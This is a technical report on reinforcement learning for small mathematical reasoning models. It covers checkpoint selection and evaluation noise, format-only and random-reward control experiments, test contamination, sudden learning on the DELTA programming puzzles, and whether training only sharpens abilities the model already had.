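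Scores on all seven tests fell between steps 1,000 and 2,500. AIME24 dropped from 37.00 to 18.67 over ten runs. MATH500 dropped from 86.2% to 75.0%, a loss of 56 questions out of 500 and at least 4.5 standard errors, even using the upper limit on noise. The averages at steps 2,000 and 3,000 were also low, at 40.02 and 38.59, so the low point is part of a long trough. In the Open-RS2 run, by contrast, the peak is a single checkpoint between two low ones.

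Two rows of this table contain apparent misprints. At steps 4,000 and 4,500, the AMC23 column shows 17.33 and 19.67, while the other checkpoints score between 55 and 75. The old single-run AIME24 score seems to have been left in the first column, which moved the next three scores one column to the right and dropped the MATH500 score from the row. Moving the scores back and restoring the MATH500 scores of 82.0 and 80.8 from the single-run table reproduces the printed averages of 43.90 and 43.40 exactly. The errors therefore don't affect the decline or the recovery.

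The repeated tests also make the location of the peak less certain. In the single runs, step 1,000 beat step 500 by 2.7 points (48.38 against 45.65), but in the repeated evaluation it led by only 0.3 points (48.27 against 47.93). The single-run AIME24 score of 43.33 at step 1,000 fell to 37.00 when averaged over ten runs. A drop is expected, because the single-run score had helped step 1,000 rank first. We can say with confidence only that the model peaked somewhere in the first 1,500 steps or so.

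### What "just before the turn" can mean

If the checkpoints of a run are nearly equal, chance largely determines which one scores best, and a turning point in the run is not a reliable way to predict it. The five runs on the 7,000 Open-RS questions had their best checkpoints at steps 150, 350, 450, 500 and 850. Differences in reward or algorithm might explain this spread, but random choice would also produce one.

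If "around" means within 100 steps, about 5 of the 17 checkpoints in a short run would count as a match. Eight matches in ten runs would then be unlikely by chance, provided someone had located the turns without seeing the scores. We can't assume that, because Wang and colleagues published no rule for placing the dashed lines.

The weaker claim that the model gets worse after the format curve becomes unstable may still be true. The DeepScaleR run fits this claim, since its best checkpoint and its turn both come before the trough. Open-RS1 may fit too. A straight line fitted to its 11 scores falls by 4.2 points over the run, and a slope that steep would occur by chance about 4% of the time. No other run in the table declines as clearly, and with this many runs, one such slope could easily be luck.

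The weaker version is easy to test because it does not depend on picking a single best checkpoint. One can first locate the turn from the raw format values, then compare the average held-out score of all checkpoints before it with the average after it. With eight checkpoints on each side and a noise of 1.7 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.85 points, so a real drop of 2 or 3 points would usually show up.

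### What independent tests found

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several reinforcement-learning models built from the same starting model as Tina, including the original Open-RS models but not Tina itself. They ran each AIME and AMC test with ten seeds and the larger tests with three, all on the same hardware and software. The last column below was calculated for this report from their six tests, which include OlympiadBench but not GPQA.

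| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | Change in six-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | n/a |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | +0.6 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | +0.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | −0.4 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | +1.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | +3.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | +4.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | +4.6 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on several of these tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for any of the three models, and found a robust improvement across benchmarks only for DeepScaleR. Other models gained less on AIME25 than on AIME24, an older and more widely used test, so the researchers suspect that these models overfit AIME24.

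Their verdict may be too harsh on some models. One of their figures compares the trained models' average scores with the spread of single runs of the starting model. An average of ten runs varies much less than a single run, so a gain can be real and still fall inside that spread. Answer sampling gives the changes in the last column a standard error of about 0.7 points. Measured against that error, the gains of FastCuRL and II-Thought are clear, the gain of STILL-3 is probable, and the Open-RS changes are indistinguishable from zero.

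Scores averaged over ten seeds can still differ between evaluations. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and the AIME24 score of an Open-RS model varied by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. The published DeepScaleR weights averaged 76.2% on AMC23 in their tests and 68.25% in Wang and colleagues' ten runs. Random seeds alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the sampling settings separately for each model and used different GPUs, and either could have contributed. Comparing scores from two papers is therefore a poor way to judge a gain of a few points.

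Understated starting scores are a wider problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported scores for the untrained model well below those in official releases or standardized tests. In some cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did under a better evaluation. One paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH500 before training and gained 28.8 points from training with correct answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 64.3%, which would cut the gain roughly in half.

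In the comments on the forum version, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a reader objected that a better evaluation might raise the trained models' scores too. The authors agreed that it would be ideal to re-test both models, but said the papers had not released the trained weights as far as they knew. The reader concluded that the papers offer too little evidence for their claims, which doesn't mean the claims are false. That seems right, and it also applies to the Open-RS2 checkpoint.

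### Choosing without the test scores

The usual alternative is to choose the checkpoint on a separate validation set and use the test questions only for the final report. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) takes this approach with agents that work in a computer terminal. It selects the checkpoint with the best validation success, then tests it on the benchmarks. It applies the same rule to every method it compares against, so a method that peaks and then collapses is also judged by a good checkpoint.

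A validation set has to be large to be of much use. Distinguishing two checkpoints with true accuracies of 46% and 48% by two standard errors takes about 5,000 independent answers from each. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation grew to 500. Chang and colleagues found that raising the validation set from 32 to about 310 examples improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on new questions by only 0.32 points. The checkpoint chosen with the larger set beat the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.33 to +0.35). Keeping the last checkpoint may be as good as any search when a run is stable, but in a run like DeepScaleR it would have meant keeping a model worse than the starting one.

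Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026) guard against that outcome in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a form of GRPO and kept a checkpoint only if it beat the pre-GRPO model on an independent validation set. This rule limits the damage from a bad run, although with enough checkpoints one may pass by luck.

Validation does not help if the scorer is wrong, as in Hou's layout-only runs. *PragReST* (2026) chooses checkpoints on new questions that do not overlap with the test benchmarks, but scores them with the same automated judge that supplied the training reward. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much accuracy is lost by relying on an imperfect score. In 39 runs with nine checkpoints each, choosing by the imperfect score alone selected a checkpoint 12.9 points less accurate than the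 best one. Checking 64 answers against the correct verdict, about seven per checkpoint, and using them to correct the score reduced the loss to 2.8 points. With 1,024 checks, the loss was below 1 point.

Another approach uses only data that training has already produced. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) ranks the questions from the 100 training steps before each checkpoint by the model's uncertainty, measured as the average negative log-probability per token of its answers. It then scores the checkpoint by its average reward on roughly the most uncertain 3 to 10% of those questions. The idea is that nearly every checkpoint solves the easy questions, so the hard ones are more useful for comparing checkpoints.

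They tested the method on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, three training sets and four mathematics benchmarks, for 36 comparisons. By their count, the checkpoint it chose scored at least as high as those chosen by the competing methods in 20 of them. Its choices averaged 19.9% across all 36, compared with 18.7% for the last checkpoint and 18.5% for selection on a validation set.

About 60% of the advantage over the last checkpoint comes from AMC23, the smallest of the four tests, where one question counts for 2.5 points. Without AMC23, the advantage falls from 1.2 to 0.6 points. Each result averages only three training seeds, with standard deviations often as large as the differences between methods. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the percentage of hard questions by its results on MATH500, one of their four test benchmarks, which reintroduces some selection bias. The method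 takes almost no compute, so it is worth trying on the public Tina logs if they include rewards and probabilities for individual answers.

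## Experiments that change the reward

A held-out test can confirm that a model improved, but it can't show which part of the reward caused the improvement. To find out, researchers repeat the training with a reward that doesn't depend on whether answers are correct, such as a format-only reward, which is based on layout, or a random reward, which is assigned by chance. If accuracy jumps just as much under one of these rewards, the original jump is not evidence that the model learned to solve more problems from feedback on its answers. The improvement may still be useful. For example, a model that used to keep generating text until the software cut it off will score higher once it stops and states the answer it had already reached.

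### The first 15 steps

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained six models with GRPO on the DeepScaleR questions. Their format reward checks only that the answer contains a box with valid mathematical notation inside, so a wrong number in a proper box gets the full reward. In their main run, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, more than 85% of the total gain in accuracy came within about the first 15 steps. The format-only run matched standard GRPO, which rewards correct answers, over those steps but then hardly improved through step 100.

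The jump looks steep partly because each step uses a large batch. A batch holds 128 questions with eight answers each, so 15 steps use as many answers as 480 steps of a Tina run.

The table shows average accuracy on AIME24, MATH500 and AMC23. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the format-only gain as a share of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

| Model | Before training | Format-only | Correct answers | Share of gain |
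|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

The gain from the correctness reward beyond that from the format reward depends heavily on the starting model. It is 5 to 8 points for the Llama and Mistral models but only 1 or 2 points for the two smaller Qwen models, which is within the noise of a single test run.

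Part of the early gain comes from reduced repetition. Before training, the 7B model often repeated itself, for example by writing one answer box after another, but it had mostly stopped by step 15. Greedy decoding is prone to such loops, which may explain why the untrained model scored only 50.8% on MATH500 under greedy decoding but 61.7% when Xin and colleagues sampled its answers. Format-only training raised the greedy score by about 22 points and the sampled score by only 8.4.

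In the sampled test, rewarding format alone raised the share of well-formatted answers from 87.3% to 96.3%. If badly formatted answers always scored zero and well-formatted ones were no more accurate than before, this change would have raised accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, about three-quarters of the actual gain. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy to 74.0%, and by the same calculation better formatting would account for less than half of that gain.

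Xin and colleagues also tried a reward for format and length together, which is highest when an answer uses half the available space. The 7B model scored 56.8 with this reward and 53.0 with a reward for correct answers, but two AIME24 questions account for more than half of the difference. Under every reward, answers became shorter for the first 30 steps. They then grew again in the run with the length reward, while the other runs showed only a brief rise. The length reward therefore caused this reversal in completion length. The same cause could help explain the Tina runs that reward length, but not Open-RS1 or Open-RS2, which have no length reward.

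### Format-only and random controls beside the real reward

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that samples many answers from the base model and trains the model to imitate the correct ones. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA, and the task was to filter and transform a range of integers and report one number. GRPO ran for 300 steps with 64 answers per step and a cap of 4,352 tokens. Two control runs used the same questions and settings, but one rewarded any answer that finished with an explicit result, and the other gave random rewards.

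| Training | Greedy accuracy | Truncated | Sampled accuracy (mean@8) | Greedy accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 4.3% | 42.5% | 88.0% |
| GRPO, correct answers | 78.8% | 8.7% | 77.1% | 92.7% |
| GRPO, format-only | 63.7% | 1.0% | 60.3% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, random | 47.7% | 4.7% | 33.6% | 85.0% |
| Rejection sampling | 69.6% | 2.0% | 54.4% | 90.9% |

The truncation figures are for the greedy test on the counting task. The two controls have one seed each, while the rows for correct answers and rejection sampling average three seeds. The correct-answer run with the same seed as the controls scored 78.7%, with 6.7% truncated.

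Under greedy decoding, the format-only model finished ten more of the 300 problems than the base model but solved eleven fewer, a loss small enough that it could be noise. It scored 15 points below the model trained with the real reward, a gap of about four standard errors, so on this task the gain under greedy decoding depended on rewarding correct answers. The random reward clearly lowered accuracy, by almost 20 points.

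The format-only reward did, however, raise sampled accuracy by 18 points, more than rejection sampling did, even though rejection sampling trained only on correct answers. The base model's sampled accuracy was 25 points below its greedy accuracy, and after format-only training the gap was 3 points. Like much of the rise in Hou's standard run, this gain came from more consistent answers rather than better greedy ones.

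Better layout can explain only part of the rise. The share of sampled answers with an explicit result went from 77% to 99%. Even if every answer without one had been wrong, that change would account for at most about 12 of the 18 points. The scorer was also lenient. If it found no labeled or boxed result in a finished answer, it accepted the last integer. Chaudhry had first used a stricter rule that rejected 3,326 correct answers out of 49,600 completions, often over details such as bold type. Under that rule, it would have been even easier to mistake better layout for better counting.

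On GSM8K, which was not used in training, the model rewarded only for format did as well as the model rewarded for correct answers. A gain on an outside benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a model learned anything general from the correctness reward.

GRPO beat rejection sampling by 8 to 11 points in greedy accuracy on three sets of training questions, even though only rejection sampling's settings were tuned. Running rejection sampling in three rounds, with new samples drawn from the updated model, recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. The rest could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its constant resampling or its higher learning rate. This experiment does not separate the three.

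### A switch between formats learned in pretraining

Qwen's developers have not published its pretraining data, so it is hard to tell where a behavior that appears during reinforcement learning came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. Three of the datasets in these mixtures have recognizable solution formats. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions with a fixed name, OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 explains its solutions in ordinary language. The researchers could therefore count how often each format appeared in the models' output.

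They then trained the models on GSM8K questions, mostly with PPO, and rewarded only correct answers. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within the first pass through the questions. Its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time.

To see how a switch can produce such a gain, suppose a model answers 30% of questions in code and gets half of those right, and answers the other 70% in prose and gets a tenth of those right. Its overall accuracy is 22%. If it starts answering every question in code, and its code is right as often as before, accuracy rises to 50%. The change is real, and a fair scorer would detect it on new questions, but the model was already getting half of its code answers right before the switch.

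The switch can also make a model worse. One 150-million-parameter model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, then switched to TinyGSM and improved. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new model began with similar shares and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but it switched to OpenMathInstruct1 and its overall accuracy fell. The 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets switched to ordinary language, although that was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was its most accurate.

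These are among the clearest cases of an abrupt format shift in small models. The plots use a logarithmic axis, which stretches the early part of training, so the switch would look even sharper on a linear one. A reward for correct answers was enough to change the format without any format reward, which makes it less puzzling that the Tina STILL-3 run also has a turning point without one.

GRPO produced the same kind of switch but was less stable than PPO. In one run the model seemed to be settling on ordinary language, then switched to the TinyGSM format. Accuracy dropped during the switch and recovered once the new format was dominant. The format curve was unstable, as in the Tina turn, but here accuracy changed too.

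Switching does not account for all of the improvement. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM still improved, though it had no other solution format to switch from. The 1-billion-parameter models also improved on MATH-500, a harder test than the GSM8K questions used in training, with one rising from 33.4% to 43.6%. The largest gains came in models whose pretraining had included synthetic problems similar to those in MATH, so these gains may also have drawn on existing ability.

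### Random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it started at 49.4%. After 300 steps, accuracy had risen by 29.1 points with a reward for correct answers, 24.1 with a reward for specific incorrect answers, 21.4 with a random reward, and 13.8 with a reward for any non-empty answer box. Most of these runs improved sharply within the first 50 steps.

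Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to what they call code reasoning. The model wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Under most of the rewards, the share of answers with code reached about 90% within 15 steps. Under the random reward, it rose more slowly, eventually to 95.6%.

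Two further experiments suggest that the habit of reasoning in code contributes to the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points, and the format reward no longer improved the model when it applied only to answers without Python. The incorrect-answer reward still worked on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code reasoning is only part of the explanation, and less repetition may be another part.

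Random rewards can favor a habit even though their upward and downward pushes should cancel. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule. With a 20% limit, a token whose probability is 0.1 reaches its upper limit at 0.12, and beyond that only downward pushes count. A token at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, since a probability can't exceed 1, but it can fall below its lower limit of 0.72, where only upward pushes count. Clipping therefore tends to preserve what the model already does often. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer worked reliably, and accuracy drifted up or down depending on the seed. Chaudhry made only one update per batch, so clipping should have had no effect, which is consistent with the failure of the random reward in that study.

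Random and incorrect rewards either failed to improve Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Smaller models also benefited less from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only after about 100 steps, and by just 4.9 points on AMC. DeepSeek-AI built Tina's starting model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but further training on long worked solutions may have left fewer easy gains from random rewards.

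### Weak baselines, memorized tests and model strength

The Qwen gains are measured from the low baseline that Chandak and colleagues criticized. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the untrained model. Compared with that score, the random-reward model is only about 6.5 points better and the format-reward model is about 1 point worse, although the evaluations used different settings. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards.

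Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen reproduced none. When they trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same idea, proposing that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers.

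Contamination cannot explain every gain from a reward that ignores correctness, although the evidence for it is strong. Xin and colleagues tested their models on AIME25, Minerva and LiveMathBench, where Wu and colleagues found little or no memorization. The format-only reward raised the average score from 5.2% to 14.6%, while a reward for correct answers raised it to 16.3%. Disabling clipping did not remove the gains from their format-and-length reward either.

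*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third explanation, that stronger models gain more because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. It also argues that its training questions were not in Qwen's training data, but this does not answer Wu and colleagues, whose evidence concerns the test questions.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on saved checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 7B, using synthetic arithmetic problems. At one checkpoint, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%, and four of eight runs reached 59% or more. The problems were newly generated, so memorized test questions can't explain the gains. The number of correct answers in the training batches can't fully explain them either, because when two checkpoints were trained on identical answers with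 identical random rewards, the later one gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a math problem and the surrounding template. One of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction and template, no run exceeded 23%. The model had no problems to practice on, so the successful run must have brought out an ability it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have become better at choosing among possible answers.

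Their best runs need cautious reading because picking the best of 32 seeds by test accuracy uses information about correctness, which a random reward doesn't contain. Average effects were smaller. Across twelve checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the one small model they tested, correct rewards worked well and random rewards remained weak.

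According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the dispute is still open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. In all of the explanations, the gain relies on something the model had before this training. For reading a training curve, that matters more than which explanation is right. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running spurious rewards as routine controls.

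### How much depends on correct answers

The gain that remains after controlling for format is the gain from the real reward minus the gain from a format-only reward. It is about 15 points in the studies by Shao and by Chaudhry and 18 to 22 points in Hou's, but only 1 to 8 points for most of the models that Xin and colleagues trained. In the Tina runs, it is indistinguishable from zero.

Some of this variation comes from how much a model can improve through better layout. A base model that repeats itself or fails to state its answer can improve quickly without learning any mathematics. If a model already finishes its answers, better layout helps less, so further improvement is more likely to depend on the correctness reward.

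A format reward can also do harm. It caused the 0.5-billion-parameter model to lose most of its accuracy while its formatting became perfect. One likely reason the outcomes differ is that a model can satisfy a format rule either by reasoning to the end and stating the result or by skipping the reasoning and filling in the template. Both earn the same format reward, but only the first helps accuracy. A rising format curve is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, even though changing one can strongly affect the other.

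In Chaudhry's study, the part of the gain that needs correct answers came mostly from harder problems. On the easiest third, the base model already scored 92%. On the hardest third, GRPO with correct answers raised greedy accuracy from 29% to 58%, which accounts for 85% of its total gain. This is the best evidence among these experiments that the reward taught the model something beyond layout, although the base model could already solve nearly all the problems in a 100-problem sample when given 64 attempts.

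## Tasks the model could not solve before training

Most of the gains described so far came on problems the starting model could already solve occasionally. A harder test uses problems it never solves, where more consistent answers or a tidier layout can't explain a success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of programming problems built for this purpose. On some of them, a small model's success rate stayed near zero for hundreds of steps and then rose steeply to almost 100%.

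### Puzzles in an invented language

DELTA's main puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colored marks. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's drawings with a new, small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so neither could have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The language has two kinds of working parts. A puller removes the first mark from the tape and routes the robot according to the mark's color, and a painter adds a mark to the end of the tape.

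In the puzzle family called HAS, the program must accept a robot if a given sequence, such as BRRR (one blue mark and three red ones), appears anywhere on its tape. This is difficult because a mark that breaks one match can also start another. On the tape BBRRR, the second B breaks the match that began with the first but starts a new one. In an answer that Sun and colleagues published, the untrained model's program rejects the robot at this point and leaves out the type of each part, which the language requires. The trained model's program returns to the state "one B matched" and accepts the robot. The right state to return to depends on the sequence, so memorizing one program is not enough.

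The HAS family has 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. A full solution must pass every test case. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct found no full solution in 128 attempts per puzzle.

### From almost no solutions to almost all

Sun and colleagues first trained the model with a binary reward of 1 for a full solution and 0 for anything else. Every answer scored 0, so the model learned nothing. They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with full solutions still below 0.01% of answers. Partial credit has a weakness here, because a program that rejects every robot earns credit for every test in which rejection is correct.

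Sun and colleagues succeeded by using the two rewards in sequence, starting with a partial-credit warm-up and then switching to the binary reward. The rate of full solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose rapidly to nearly 100%. On the test puzzles, pass@k went from zero to about 100%.

They call this "grokking", a term for networks that memorize their training examples and only much later succeed on new ones. In their run, the training score was also near zero until the jump, so it resembles grokking mainly in the shape of the curve.

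The 450 steps before the jump used about 345,600 answers, since each step covers 48 puzzles with 16 answers each. That is as many answers as 10,800 steps of a Tina run, and it took 29 passes through the training puzzles. Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the wait by mixing earlier correct answers back into the groups, which made the jump come earlier but slowed the climb afterwards. Also showing the model its failed test cases and letting it continue made the jump come earlier but made training less stable.

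The same shape appeared in three other runs. One trained a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the HAS puzzles. Another trained the 4-billion-parameter model on REGEX, a Manufactoria family in which the tape must match a longer pattern. That model's success rate collapsed when training continued past the plateau. For these two runs, Sun and colleagues show only success rates on training puzzles.

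The third run used BouncingSim, where the model writes programs that predict the positions of bouncing objects. The model's success rate in training jumped to about 70% near step 200. After training, it solved 70 to 85% of new problems of the same difficulty, but less than 10% of the hard ones. It also solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two skills it had practiced separately, compared with almost none before training. The starting model could already occasionally solve REGEX problems and some BouncingSim problems, so these runs are stronger evidence that improvement can be sudden than that a model can learn from zero.

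### Format, warm-up and seeds

Held-out tests are stronger evidence against a pure format shift than the reward curve is. The scorer runs each program on robots with different tapes, so a well-formatted program with the wrong logic fails.

Learning the syntax of a new language is still partly a matter of format, and the untrained model's published answer got the syntax wrong. Sun and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate syntax from method. They trained the model on basic Manufactoria puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families, REGEX or COMPR, which compares binary numbers. Both families use the same language and are about equally hard. When training moved on to HAS, the model trained on REGEX mastered it, while the success rate of the model trained on COMPR stayed low. Practice with the syntax was therefore not enough, and the model apparently also needed a method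 for matching patterns.

The warm-up gave the model no solutions but scored better failed attempts above worse ones, and the model's partial scores rose gradually before the steep rise in full solutions. For the next 450 steps, Sun and colleagues describe only the rate of full solutions, which could have grown a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, while the curve looked flat. Plotting the partial score over the same steps would show whether the model was improving steadily.

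With this recipe, the model never found a full solution to PREPEND, a harder task family in which the program must put marks at the front of the tape. Partial credit rose a little and then stalled.

The published settings list a single random seed. The jump is unlikely to be a fluke, because it recurred with other tasks and another model. But another seed might move the jump by hundreds of steps, which makes the comparison of methods for shortening the wait before it less certain.

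### What zero in 128 attempts means

A language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so it could still produce a correct answer even if none appeared in the samples. For a single puzzle, 128 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. If the model failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles, there were 12,800 failures, and the average success rate was probably below about 0.02%.

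A model can have relevant ability even at a much lower success rate. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) analyzes a model that is competent at short pieces of a task but must chain many of them together. Its chance of completing the task shrinks exponentially with the number of pieces. If an answer needs twenty correct choices and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. The untrained model's failed answer is consistent with this, because it contained a plan to track partial matches with a chain of states but got the details wrong.

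The training probably turned pieces of pattern matching that the model partly had into a procedure that works on new puzzles nearly every time, rather than creating the idea from nothing. Under this report's definition, that is a capability change, because the model now solves problems it could not solve before in any practical number of attempts. Someone who reserves "new ability" for answers that had zero probability before training would disagree, but no training could produce a new ability by that standard.

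### The case that training only sharpens

Sharpening means making answers that a model can already produce more frequent. The main evidence for it comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts on some tests. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as attempts increased. On Minerva, a science and mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a training run done for the paper, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

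Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind the models' correct answers to the hardest questions they had solved. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions in grade-school mathematics and for five of the six clear cases on AIME24.

They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity:

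perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The trained model's answers had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's most typical answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model was already likely to produce these reasoning paths. This test covered only two problems, and it is weak evidence because a few unlikely tokens barely change the perplexity of a long answer. Suppose two 1,000-token answers differ in only three tokens, and the base model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.9 in one answer and 0.01 in the other. The second answer is 729,000 times less likely, but its perplexity is only 1.4% higher. A few such tokens separate a correct route from a wrong one in a Manufactoria program.

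The count of solved problems is stronger evidence, and a recent study of small reasoning models supports the same conclusion. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models, including several built on the Tina starting model, with the models they were trained from. It divides each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and "reach". Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped. The subtraction is needed because a model can easily fail eight times through bad luck.

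With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. When the model had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from solving problems more reliably. Newly solvable problems never added more than 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics test sets. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by drawing new answers or reading the old ones, and confirmed only about five as newly solved. The original Open-RS3 model's physics score changed by 0.3 points at the token limit used in training, with a margin of error that includes zero.

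These results come from ordinary training on mixed mathematics questions, so they don't contradict DELTA, which used one narrow family of problems and gave partial credit until the model began to succeed. Yang's own training experiment also fits the DELTA stages, because the model's success rate on a problem rose only after it had sampled a correct answer.

### Does every gain have a price?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical reason for the losses at large k. In Liu's model, an answer uses one of several strategies, and the chance of solving problem *x* is

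*p*ₓ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ·*q*ₓⱼ

Here *w*ⱼ is the share of attempts that use strategy *j*, and *q*ₓⱼ is the chance that strategy *j* solves problem *x*. The strategy's average success over all problems is *f*ⱼ. Training multiplies each *w*ⱼ by exp(τ*f*ⱼ), where τ grows with training, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. A strategy with above-average success therefore gains share.

Suppose strategy A always solves 80% of the problems and strategy B the other 20%, and the base model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If training makes the model use A 95% of the time and B 5%, pass@1 rises to 77%, but pass@8 falls to about 87%, because eight attempts now often don't include B. Liu proves that when every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the success rate falls on the hardest problems,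 the base model's pass@k must exceed the trained model's at some k.

Liu illustrates this with published scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The trained model led the base model by 14.9 points at one attempt and 3.0 points at 64 attempts, but trailed it by 0.8 points at 256, a difference small enough to be noise. On MATH500, the base model did not catch up within 256 attempts.

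The theorem holds for shifting attempts between fixed strategies. But the values *q*ₓⱼ never change, so Liu's model leaves out the possibility that training improves a strategy or assembles a new one. The conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" depends on that omission. Liu also proves an exception in which one strategy is at least as good as every other on every problem, so moving toward it doesn't reduce success on any of them. HAS looks like such a case, since one method of pattern matching solves the whole family. Performance could still fall on unrelated tasks.

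### Replies to the pass@k evidence

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in average pass@256 can hide new solutions. If the model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can narrow the range of answers and so lower pass@256 on other problems. In the paper's run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

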